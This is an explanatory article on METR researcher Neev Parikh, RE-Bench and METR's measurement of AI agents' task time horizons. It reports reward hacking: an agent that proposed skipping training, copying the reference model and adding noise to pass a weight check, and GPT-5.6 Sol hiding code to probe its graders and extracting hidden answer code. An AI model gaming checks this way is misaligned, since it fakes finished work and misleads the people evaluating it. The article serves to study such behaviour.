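# Neev Parikh and METR's measurement of AI agents' task time horizons

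## Who is Neev Parikh, and what did RE-Bench measure?

Neev Parikh is a computer scientist who studies what advanced AI systems can do. He is known for his work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and especially for his part in RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a 2024 set of machine-learning research problems that METR gave to both AI systems and human experts.

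The AI systems in question are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, so that they can type a command on a computer, read the output and continue for many steps. The software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop is called the scaffold. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has an even chance of success according to a fitted curve.

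METR began as ARC Evals, a part of the Alignment Research Center. It describes its purpose as finding out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. Donations provide most of its funding, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access that they provide. It also needs their cooperation for its closest examinations, which can limit what it publishes. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

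Parikh earned a master's degree in computer science at Brown University, where he researched reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results). He then worked on data and machine-learning products at the payments company Stripe before joining METR, according to METR's staff profile *Neev Parikh*. As of September 2026 he was also a mentor at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, whose page *Neev Parikh* listed him as a member of technical staff at METR. He leads METR's work on deceptive capabilities, which examines whether and how well models can take subversive actions, according to *Neev Parikh*, a page from Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's funders.

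Parikh contributed to METR's measurements, but his role is easy to overstate. He is one of many coauthors of the RE-Bench paper, whose first author is Hjalmar Wijk. Thomas Kwa and Ben West led *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, and Parikh is again one of many coauthors. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, and Parikh is not among its eleven named contributors.

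### Seven research problems

METR built RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) because it worried that AI systems might come to automate AI research. Parikh explained the reasoning in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview recorded in December 2024 for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A model that is very good at AI research can probably help improve itself, and that feedback could quickly raise its abilities in quite different areas, so skill at AI research works as an early warning. METR had earlier worried more about agents that copy themselves and survive on their own, but Parikh expected it to give that concern less attention from then on.

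The benchmark has only seven tasks, which METR calls environments. Two are scored on speed. The goal of one is to write a GPU kernel (low-level code tuned to a graphics processor) that computes a given function as fast as possible, and the goal of the other is to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model.

Three more tasks reward a low loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In one, the participant gets a language model with a corrupted embedding layer, the table that turns pieces of text into numbers, plus a smaller intact model to help with the repair. METR shuffled the table's entries but doesn't tell the participant this. Another task is to build a language model without division, exponentiation and other operations that standard designs rely on. Parikh admitted that this is contrived, but nobody on the internet has written a tutorial for it,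 and METR wanted to see whether an agent could come up with its own ideas. The scaling-law task is closer to daily work at a large AI company. The participant must use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger model and the loss it would reach.

The remaining two tasks score a model's answers. One is to use reinforcement learning to make GPT-2, a small, old language model, better at answering questions. The other, which needs no GPU, is to write a scaffold that lets GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in Rust.

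The fine-tuning script makes a good example of how the scoring works. The script copies a model, converts its format and trains it, and the participant has to make all this faster without changing the outcome. As METR supplies it, the script takes about 300 seconds; the human reference solution takes 94, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The person who designed a task also wrote its reference solution, typically over several days and sometimes about a week. METR then puts every task on a common scale:

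normalized score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Handing back the original code scores 0, and matching the reference scores 1. Scores above 1 are possible. For the two speed tasks, the "result" in the formula is the logarithm of the running time, so each halving of the time adds the same amount to the score. Cutting the script's running time to about 168 seconds would score 0.5. METR left some easy improvements near the bottom of the scale so that weak participants would not all score zero, so going from 0 to 0.3 takes much less skill than going from 0.7 to 1.

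One agent found another way to speed up the script. METR's check compared the final model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with those of a reference model and allowed a small difference. The agent proposed to skip the training, copy the reference model into place and add small random values to some of its weights. This is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. METR had done nothing to provoke it. Parikh called it unsubtle cheating that a manual review would catch. He contrasted it with using a glitch to jump through a wall in a video game. The player still reaches the goal, but the agent had skipped the training, which was the point of the exercise. When the interviewer said the random values looked like an attempt to cover its tracks, Parikh agreed that to some extent they did.

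### Agents against experts

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts. These were people found through the staff's professional contacts, graduate students from top programs, and applicants for engineering jobs at METR who had passed earlier rounds. METR matched people to tasks that suited their background and let them browse the web and use language models. According to the RE-Bench paper, 82% of the attempts improved on the starting code and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. That is about the right spread for a test that should be feasible but leave room for improvement.

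METR then compared agents and humans at equal total time. An eight-hour time budget could cover one eight-hour run, four two-hour runs, or sixteen thirty-minute runs, each starting on a freshly reset machine with no memory of the others. Only the best result counted, a strategy known as best-of-k. To estimate the average score this strategy yields, METR drew k runs at random from its pool, took the top score, and repeated this many times. It estimated human scores for budgets beyond eight hours in the same way. The human score at 32 hours, for example, is the expected best result of four different experts who each worked for eight hours.

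The agents ran on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1-preview. Wijk and colleagues found that with a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

The order flipped because humans and agents used their time differently. Human experts got almost nothing done in the first two hours, Parikh said, because they were reading the code, looking up what others had tried and working out what the problem was. That preparation helped them later. An agent would write a first solution within about three minutes, run it, and make some progress within fifteen. Then it tended to get stuck, repeating variations on its first idea. Some agents repeatedly ran out of GPU memory without fixing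 the cause, or made an unfounded assumption early on and never revisited it. For all the models tested, restarting from scratch sixteen times worked much better than one eight-hour run.

Parikh thought the agents had trouble planning far enough ahead and then carrying out a coherent series of steps. He called the missing ability "long horizonness". He did not think a lack of memory was the cause. When a command produced too much output, METR's scaffold cut it short and saved the full version to a file that the agent could open, but he could not recall an agent ever opening one.

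The choice of scaffold also affected the results, in ways METR could not fully explain. Claude did somewhat better in thirty-minute runs and with Modular, METR's own simple loop, while o1-preview did better in two-hour runs and with AIDE, an open-source scaffold that searches through a branching tree of candidate solutions and edits a single Python file. Parikh guessed that this was because o1-preview seemed to tend to answer questions rather than take actions, but added that results from a third scaffold might contradict this.

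On the kernel task, o1-preview produced a faster solution than any human or other AI agent. A METR staff member later combined ideas from several human and AI solutions into an even faster one. An eight-hour agent run cost about $123 in model access on average, roughly a fifteenth of what METR paid a human expert for the same time, excluding GPU costs for both.

### How Parikh read the results, and what came after

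In the interview, Parikh concluded that agents improved fairly predictably as their time budget grew, and that a substantial gap remained between them and good human experts. He cautioned that METR could not recruit the very best people, many of whom work at the leading AI companies, and that the agents would have ranked lower against a stronger human field. But he also said METR had spent little effort on getting the most out of the models, and he thought the gap between what they did and what they could do was "probably quite large".

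Another difficulty, which better models do not remove, is the kind of task RE-Bench uses. Best-of-k needs a situation that can be reset and a score that the participant can check along the way, to know which attempt to keep. Most of the seven tasks have both features, but Parikh pointed out that some real-world work does not, because certain actions are hard to undo and some jobs allow only one try. Even a perfect score on RE-Bench would therefore be limited evidence about research in general. He wanted METR to work out how representative such tasks are, as well as to build more of them.

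Asked when agents would match humans at eight hours, Parikh said that he would not be that surprised if it happened in 2025, but that it could take longer. Later results do not test this guess exactly, but they are higher than the 2024 scores. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company runs five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that require internet access, and gives a model sixteen two-hour attempts, or 32 hours in total. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, slightly better than the human reference solutions, and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 1.27 in February 2026. The best agents in the 2024 tests had reached only about 0.6 on the full set at the largest time budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro also cut the fine-tuning script's running time to 47 seconds, half that of the reference solution.

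Google DeepMind nevertheless placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold for machine-learning research. One of the danger levels behind that threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. RE-Bench covers a narrow part of that work. A model that fails its tasks is therefore unlikely to speed up AI research much, but passing them does not show that a model would.

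METR has since converted the scores into passes and failures so that it can use the tasks in its time-horizon calculation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table drawn from the run logs that METR released, lists pass rates of about 1% for o1-preview, 9% for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. A pass rate of 97% leaves almost no room to tell stronger models apart. Gemini 3 Pro passed only 35% of the time in the same table, although its average score was above 1 in Google DeepMind's results. The two figures are compatible because the pass rate counts every run, while Google DeepMind mostly keeps the best of sixteen.

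### Release dates or computing power?

Parikh returns to some of this in his project ideas for MATS trainees. He still thinks models could make better use of extra computing power while they work on a benchmark, and he suggests measuring the gap and trying to narrow it. METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date, and Parikh also asks whether one could instead find out how the horizon relates to effective compute.

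Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computation, a model trained with it counts as having had twice as much. More computing power and better algorithms improve models, while time by itself does not. Because both have grown over the past several years, a chart against release dates cannot separate their effects from the passing of time.

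The choice of axis matters most when someone extends the line into the future. If time horizons closely follow effective compute, a trend by date will hold only while developers keep adding computing power and finding better algorithms at the usual pace. A shortage of chips or money would flatten the trend, and a series of algorithmic discoveries, perhaps made with AI's help, would steepen it. Parikh lists the question among his less well-scoped ideas and does not propose an answer. Outsiders can't easily settle it because AI companies seldom publish how much computation went into their leading models, whereas release dates are public.

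## How does METR measure an agent's time horizon?

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR starts with a set of tasks and a record of how long people need for them. The paper that introduced the time horizon, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks from three sources. Seven came from RE-Bench. Another 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's larger collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. HCAST tasks take people from a minute to 30 hours. The remaining 66, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), take between one second and 30 seconds.

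METR wrote the SWAA tasks because early models could not do longer tasks. GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task but passed about 65% of SWAA. In one SWAA task, which takes people about three seconds, the agent has to pick out the shell script from four files, one of which is named "run.sh". A task of about an hour might be to write a script that converts data from one format to another, where the agent has to infer the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, near the top of the scale, the agent has to make a Python tool for testing trades on past data 30 times faster by writing custom GPU code, while keeping all of the tool's functions.

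METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, mostly by adding to HCAST. The suite still includes five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. METR keeps most of the tasks private to keep them out of models' training data. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

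### Timing the humans

METR pays skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to make timed attempts at the tasks. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average. They work in the same computer environment as the agents while METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

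This setup adds seconds or even tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much when timing a two-second task. For SWAA, METR's own employees therefore used a custom web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer.

A task's human time is normally the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Completion times tend to differ by multiples, and the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the agents' success better.

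METR counts only successful human attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. It excludes failures because it thinks people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an agent. Some lacked the right expertise, some may have got bored or been interrupted, and the pay scheme gave them a reason to drop unpromising tasks. But leaving out the failures probably makes the human times too short, especially for long tasks, and so understates what agents can do. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

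Some tasks have no reliable human time. For 21 of the HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper, researchers estimated one from similar tasks and from looser trial runs done to check the task. In the 228-task suite, 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, compared with a factor of three for a single baseliner's attempt. The estimates are more common among the longest tasks, as METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. This is a problem because those tasks matter most for rating the strongest agents.

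Even an accurate human time depends on who does the task. Baseliners start without prior knowledge of the project, and METR tested how much this matters by giving outside contractors some real issues from one of its own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A two-hour task in METR's sense is therefore one that takes a competent newcomer two hours, and someone who knew the project might finish it much sooner.

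### Running and scoring the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, separate from the test. It uses these tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. One option is Triframe, in which the model writes a plan, proposes three commands based on the plan and three without it, and rates all six. The scaffold then runs the highest-rated command.

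The agent then attempts each task in the test suite in six independent runs (the 2025 paper used about eight), within limits on time and on the amount of text the model processes. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair.

METR scores each run as a pass or a failure. Many tasks allow only those two outcomes. When an HCAST task has a continuous score, the agent must reach the target METR set for the baseliners. RE-Bench's human experts had no such target, so METR assigns each RE-Bench task a human time of eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of the experts who worked for seven to nine hours. These experts had access to AI tools, which may make the pass mark somewhat high.

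This conversion loses information, since an agent that just misses the threshold gets the same result as one that achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues also tried using the sliding scores directly, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a horizon of nearly two hours, about twice its published figure. They thought this overstated its ability, because averaging a score of 50% on a task is easier than matching human performance half the time.

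METR also checks the runs for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. Each pass they change to a failure lowers the agent's time horizon.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has, for each task, a human time and the share of runs that the agent passed. It fits a curve through these points to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time alone. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, slightly adapted, the model is:

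logit p(t) = a − b·log2(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, and positive when success is more likely. a sets the agent's general level, and b is the amount the logit falls each time the human time doubles. METR estimates a and b separately for each agent by choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

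The horizon at any success rate q is the human time at which the curve crosses q. Setting p(t) equal to q and solving for t gives:

log2(horizon at q) = (a − logit q) / b

For the 50% horizon, logit q is zero, so the expression reduces to a / b. For the 80% horizon, logit q is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter. When b is small, the slope is gentle and the gap between the two horizons is wide.

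Some tasks are close variants of one another. One HCAST family consists of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can build one can probably build the others. To keep such families from dominating the fit, METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR calculates the uncertainty interval around each horizon by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from its suite, allowing repeats, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks inside each family and the runs inside each task, then fits the curve to the result. METR repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval can be very wide. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The interval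 doesn't account for errors in the human times, which the procedure treats as exact.

### An illustration with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. What follows is an illustration, not METR's published results.

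Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes log2(137/25), or about 2.45 doublings. The logit falls from 1.39 to zero over that range, so b is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.565. An eight-hour task is another 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, so its logit is −0.565 × 1.81, or about −1.02. The agent should therefore succeed in about 26% of its runs on tasks that take a person eight hours.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This pattern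 would occur if a long task were a chain of small steps that all had to go right.

Ord's model has only one parameter per agent, so the ratio of an agent's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is always ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For GPT-5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR reported 25 minutes. It also predicts a 9% success rate for GPT-5 on an eight-hour task, compared with 26% from METR's curve.

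GPT-5's success rate starts to drop on shorter tasks than a single half-life would predict, and on METR's curve it then falls more slowly. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Ord had noted that if some tasks carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others, the average success rate declines more slowly at the long end, even if the risk is constant within each task. The GPT-5 figures are evidence against a single half-life for the whole suite, but they don't show whether agents fail at a steady rate on any particular task.

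Part of the gap may also come from METR's choice of curve. The curve puts the failure rate on very easy tasks near zero, so when agents do fail some of them, the fitted slope is too gentle and the 80% horizon too short. In its March note, METR found that reasonable alternatives could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models.

Human baseliners' results depart even further from Ord's model. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and still on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give a success rate below 1%. People may be better at noticing and fixing their mistakes, but the human figures also combine people of different ability, which by itself would make the decline slower.

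### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, though many people mistake it for how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR doesn't report agents' exact times, which depend heavily on the company running the model and on the setup.

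A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do half of all the work that takes people two hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and much real work is messier. The parts of each task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. A thousand-hour task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

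At its 50% time horizon, an agent tends to pass some tasks consistently and fail others consistently, rather than having an even chance on each. METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the curve.

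This matters to anyone who plans to let an agent retry a task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

Users who need a dependable agent might prefer a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. Failures are so rare at that level that METR would need many more tasks to measure their rate. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. If one task in a hundred were broken, so that a correct answer counted as wrong, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. The choice of curve also matters far more at 99% than at lower success rates. Extending METR's curve for GPT-5 puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute, while Ord's model puts it at two minutes. Because the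 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same.

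## How fast have time horizons grown, and how reliable are the figures?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizons of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They said growth might have sped up in 2024, but they based this on only a few models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a 50% time horizon of just under an hour.

Time horizons doubled every seven months on average over six years, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The current pace is much faster. The latest reported figure, from November 2026, is a doubling about every 3.6 months, or 10-fold growth a year. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 11 and the faster one by 100.

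News coverage sometimes confuses the original growth rate with the later one. Newsroom America, in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, both wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That is roughly the rate METR later found for models released since 2023.

### A faster trend

METR re-estimated the trend in January 2026, when it replaced its original task suite (TH1) with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. For models released since the start of 2024, the doubling time was 89 days on the new suite, compared with 109 days on the old one. The table also shows the annual growth each doubling time implies.

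| Task suite and period | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| TH1, since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| TH1, since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| TH1, since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR still rounds the 196 days to seven months. The two rates since 2024 are the fastest in the table but also the least certain, because they are based on the fewest models and METR gives no intervals for them.

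The long-run figure hardly changed with the new suite, partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so both versions of the trend share the same early points.

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new suite lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

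The new doubling time of 131 days is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how much the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of TH1's 170 tasks are still in TH1.1. The result is therefore less reassuring than it may seem, because a partial change of tasks moved the estimate almost to the edge of the interval.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This seems to have mattered much less. When METR ran OpenAI's o3 on the new suite with both, the horizons were 116 and 119 minutes.

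It is also unclear whether the growth is exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown since. But Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible trends to the TH1.1 data and found that all four matched it about equally well. Their forecasts differ widely, which makes it hard to extrapolate from the data.

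### Running out of hard tasks

By early 2026 the best agents passed so many of the suite's tasks that it could barely distinguish between them. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Cotra called the benchmark nearly saturated and did not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 (interval 5.3 to 66 hours) literally.

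To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it passes. When an agent passes almost everything, the estimate depends on a few long tasks. Some of the random draws behind METR's interval leave out several of the tasks that the agent failed, and the curve then falls so slowly that it reaches 50% far beyond the longest task. Other draws include those tasks two or three times, which lowers the horizon, but not very far, because the agent still passes so many shorter tasks. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is therefore more than five times the estimate, while the lower limit is a little under half of it.

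Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in time horizons. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and this lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about five weeks of progress at the latest reported pace. That is small compared with the uncertainty intervals, but METR cited it as an example of results becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the task suite saturates.

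Two months later, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. At that point, METR had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It doesn't promise to cover every leading model, so a model's absence from the chart isn't evidence of how capable it is.

The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon and falls where METR has more tasks, but it doesn't fully avoid the shortage of long tasks because both horizons come from the same curve. METR (2026) warned in a January note on the measure's limitations that the two are not fully independent. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can go down despite the improvement.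 The similar growth of the two horizons is therefore weaker confirmation of the trend than two separate measurements would be.

### When an agent cheats

In June 2026, cheating made it hard to estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tested the model on TH1.1 before its release, and the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct, a simple scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication.

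METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures. This can make the time horizon too short, because the model might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting such runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR also thinks the instructions in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so the test setup may cause some of the cheating.

The top figure of 270 hours is also weak because the longest tasks in the suite take a person about 30 hours, and everything beyond that comes from extending the fitted curve. The gap between 11 and 270 hours, which is due to the scoring rule alone, is 4.6 doublings, or almost a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

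### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues introduced a new suite, TH2, in November, and wrote in their title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

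Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a time horizon of 12 hours. A 40-hour work week is 1.7 doublings above that, which would take about six months at that pace, so reaching it in the second half of 2026 would roughly match the trend.

At the new rate, time horizons double about every 110 days, slower than the 89 days in TH1.1 and close to the 109 days in TH1. This doesn't suggest a further speed-up, but it isn't good evidence of a slowdown either, because both the tasks and the models have changed. The figure also describes tasks whose success can be checked automatically, and agents remain weaker at work that calls for judgment.

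### How much do errors in the human times matter?

METR's intervals leave out errors in the human times, so ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Individual horizons were much less stable. Their intervals became 14% wider once the analysis included the uncertainty in the human times, assuming errors on different tasks are independent. An error that affects all tasks in the same direction is a larger danger, for example if METR's baseliners are unusually fast or slow. A shared error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

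Such an error doesn't change the doubling time, because it changes every model's horizon by the same factor. If all the human times are half what they should be, the horizons are too, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would change the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about four months at the latest reported pace.

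The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggested this could happen if METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners. The human times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the real trend would be faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data.

A separate benchmark also shows a fairly stable growth rate but uncertain levels. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, using a language model to predict how long each would take a human. It gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8 months, for leading models between June 2023 and February 2026. METR's figure for models since 2023, 131 days or 4.3 months, is within that range. But the WeirdML time horizons are much longer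 than METR's, at about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (three times METR's estimate) and 24 minutes for GPT-4 (about seven times). Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the tasks, and some may come from using predicted human times.

### Is every doubling the same size?

Even if measured perfectly, a doubling of the time horizon might not always represent the same amount of progress. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by a fixed amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the TH1.1 results. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which could rise steeply in some places and stay nearly flat in others. Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, estimated from which models passed it.

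The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this suite is not much harder for an AI model than a two-minute one. Outside that range, the relationship is close to METR's straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold increases.

To check whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. On average, both of their statistical models predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. The gains came largely from AI models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves almost coincide.

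The flat stretch could therefore distort comparisons between GPT-4 and the models that followed it, but it can't account for the rapid growth since. The leading models' horizons had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025. They grew from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every 3.3 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

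Gregory Lewis, another critic they cite, argues that no scale of AI capability has a natural unit, so a test can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. He uses figures of 293 minutes for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for that of Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. If minutes of horizon measured capability directly, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

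Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may come from how human time relates to difficulty. If each step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, agents that improve in equal steps will show exponentially growing horizons. On METR's suite, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points in its overall score, so steady gains in score appear as exponential growth in horizon.

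Lewis thinks the apparent acceleration in 2024 may also be partly an artifact. It came around the time that leading models had mastered the very short SWAA tasks and longer HCAST tasks began to distinguish between them. Suppose a long task has 100 steps that must all succeed. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% would barely affect results on a one-step task, but it would raise the success rate on the long task from 37% to 61%. Agents that improved at a constant rate could therefore seem to speed up once the measurement depended mainly on longer tasks.

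One reply is that METR's claim is about the length of tasks that agents can complete, so it does not need a unit of capability. Hours of human work matter to anyone who pays for them, and Lewis accepts that time horizons make more sense as a measure of economic usefulness than of intelligence. The objection still applies to anyone who infers from a doubled horizon that AI has become twice as capable.

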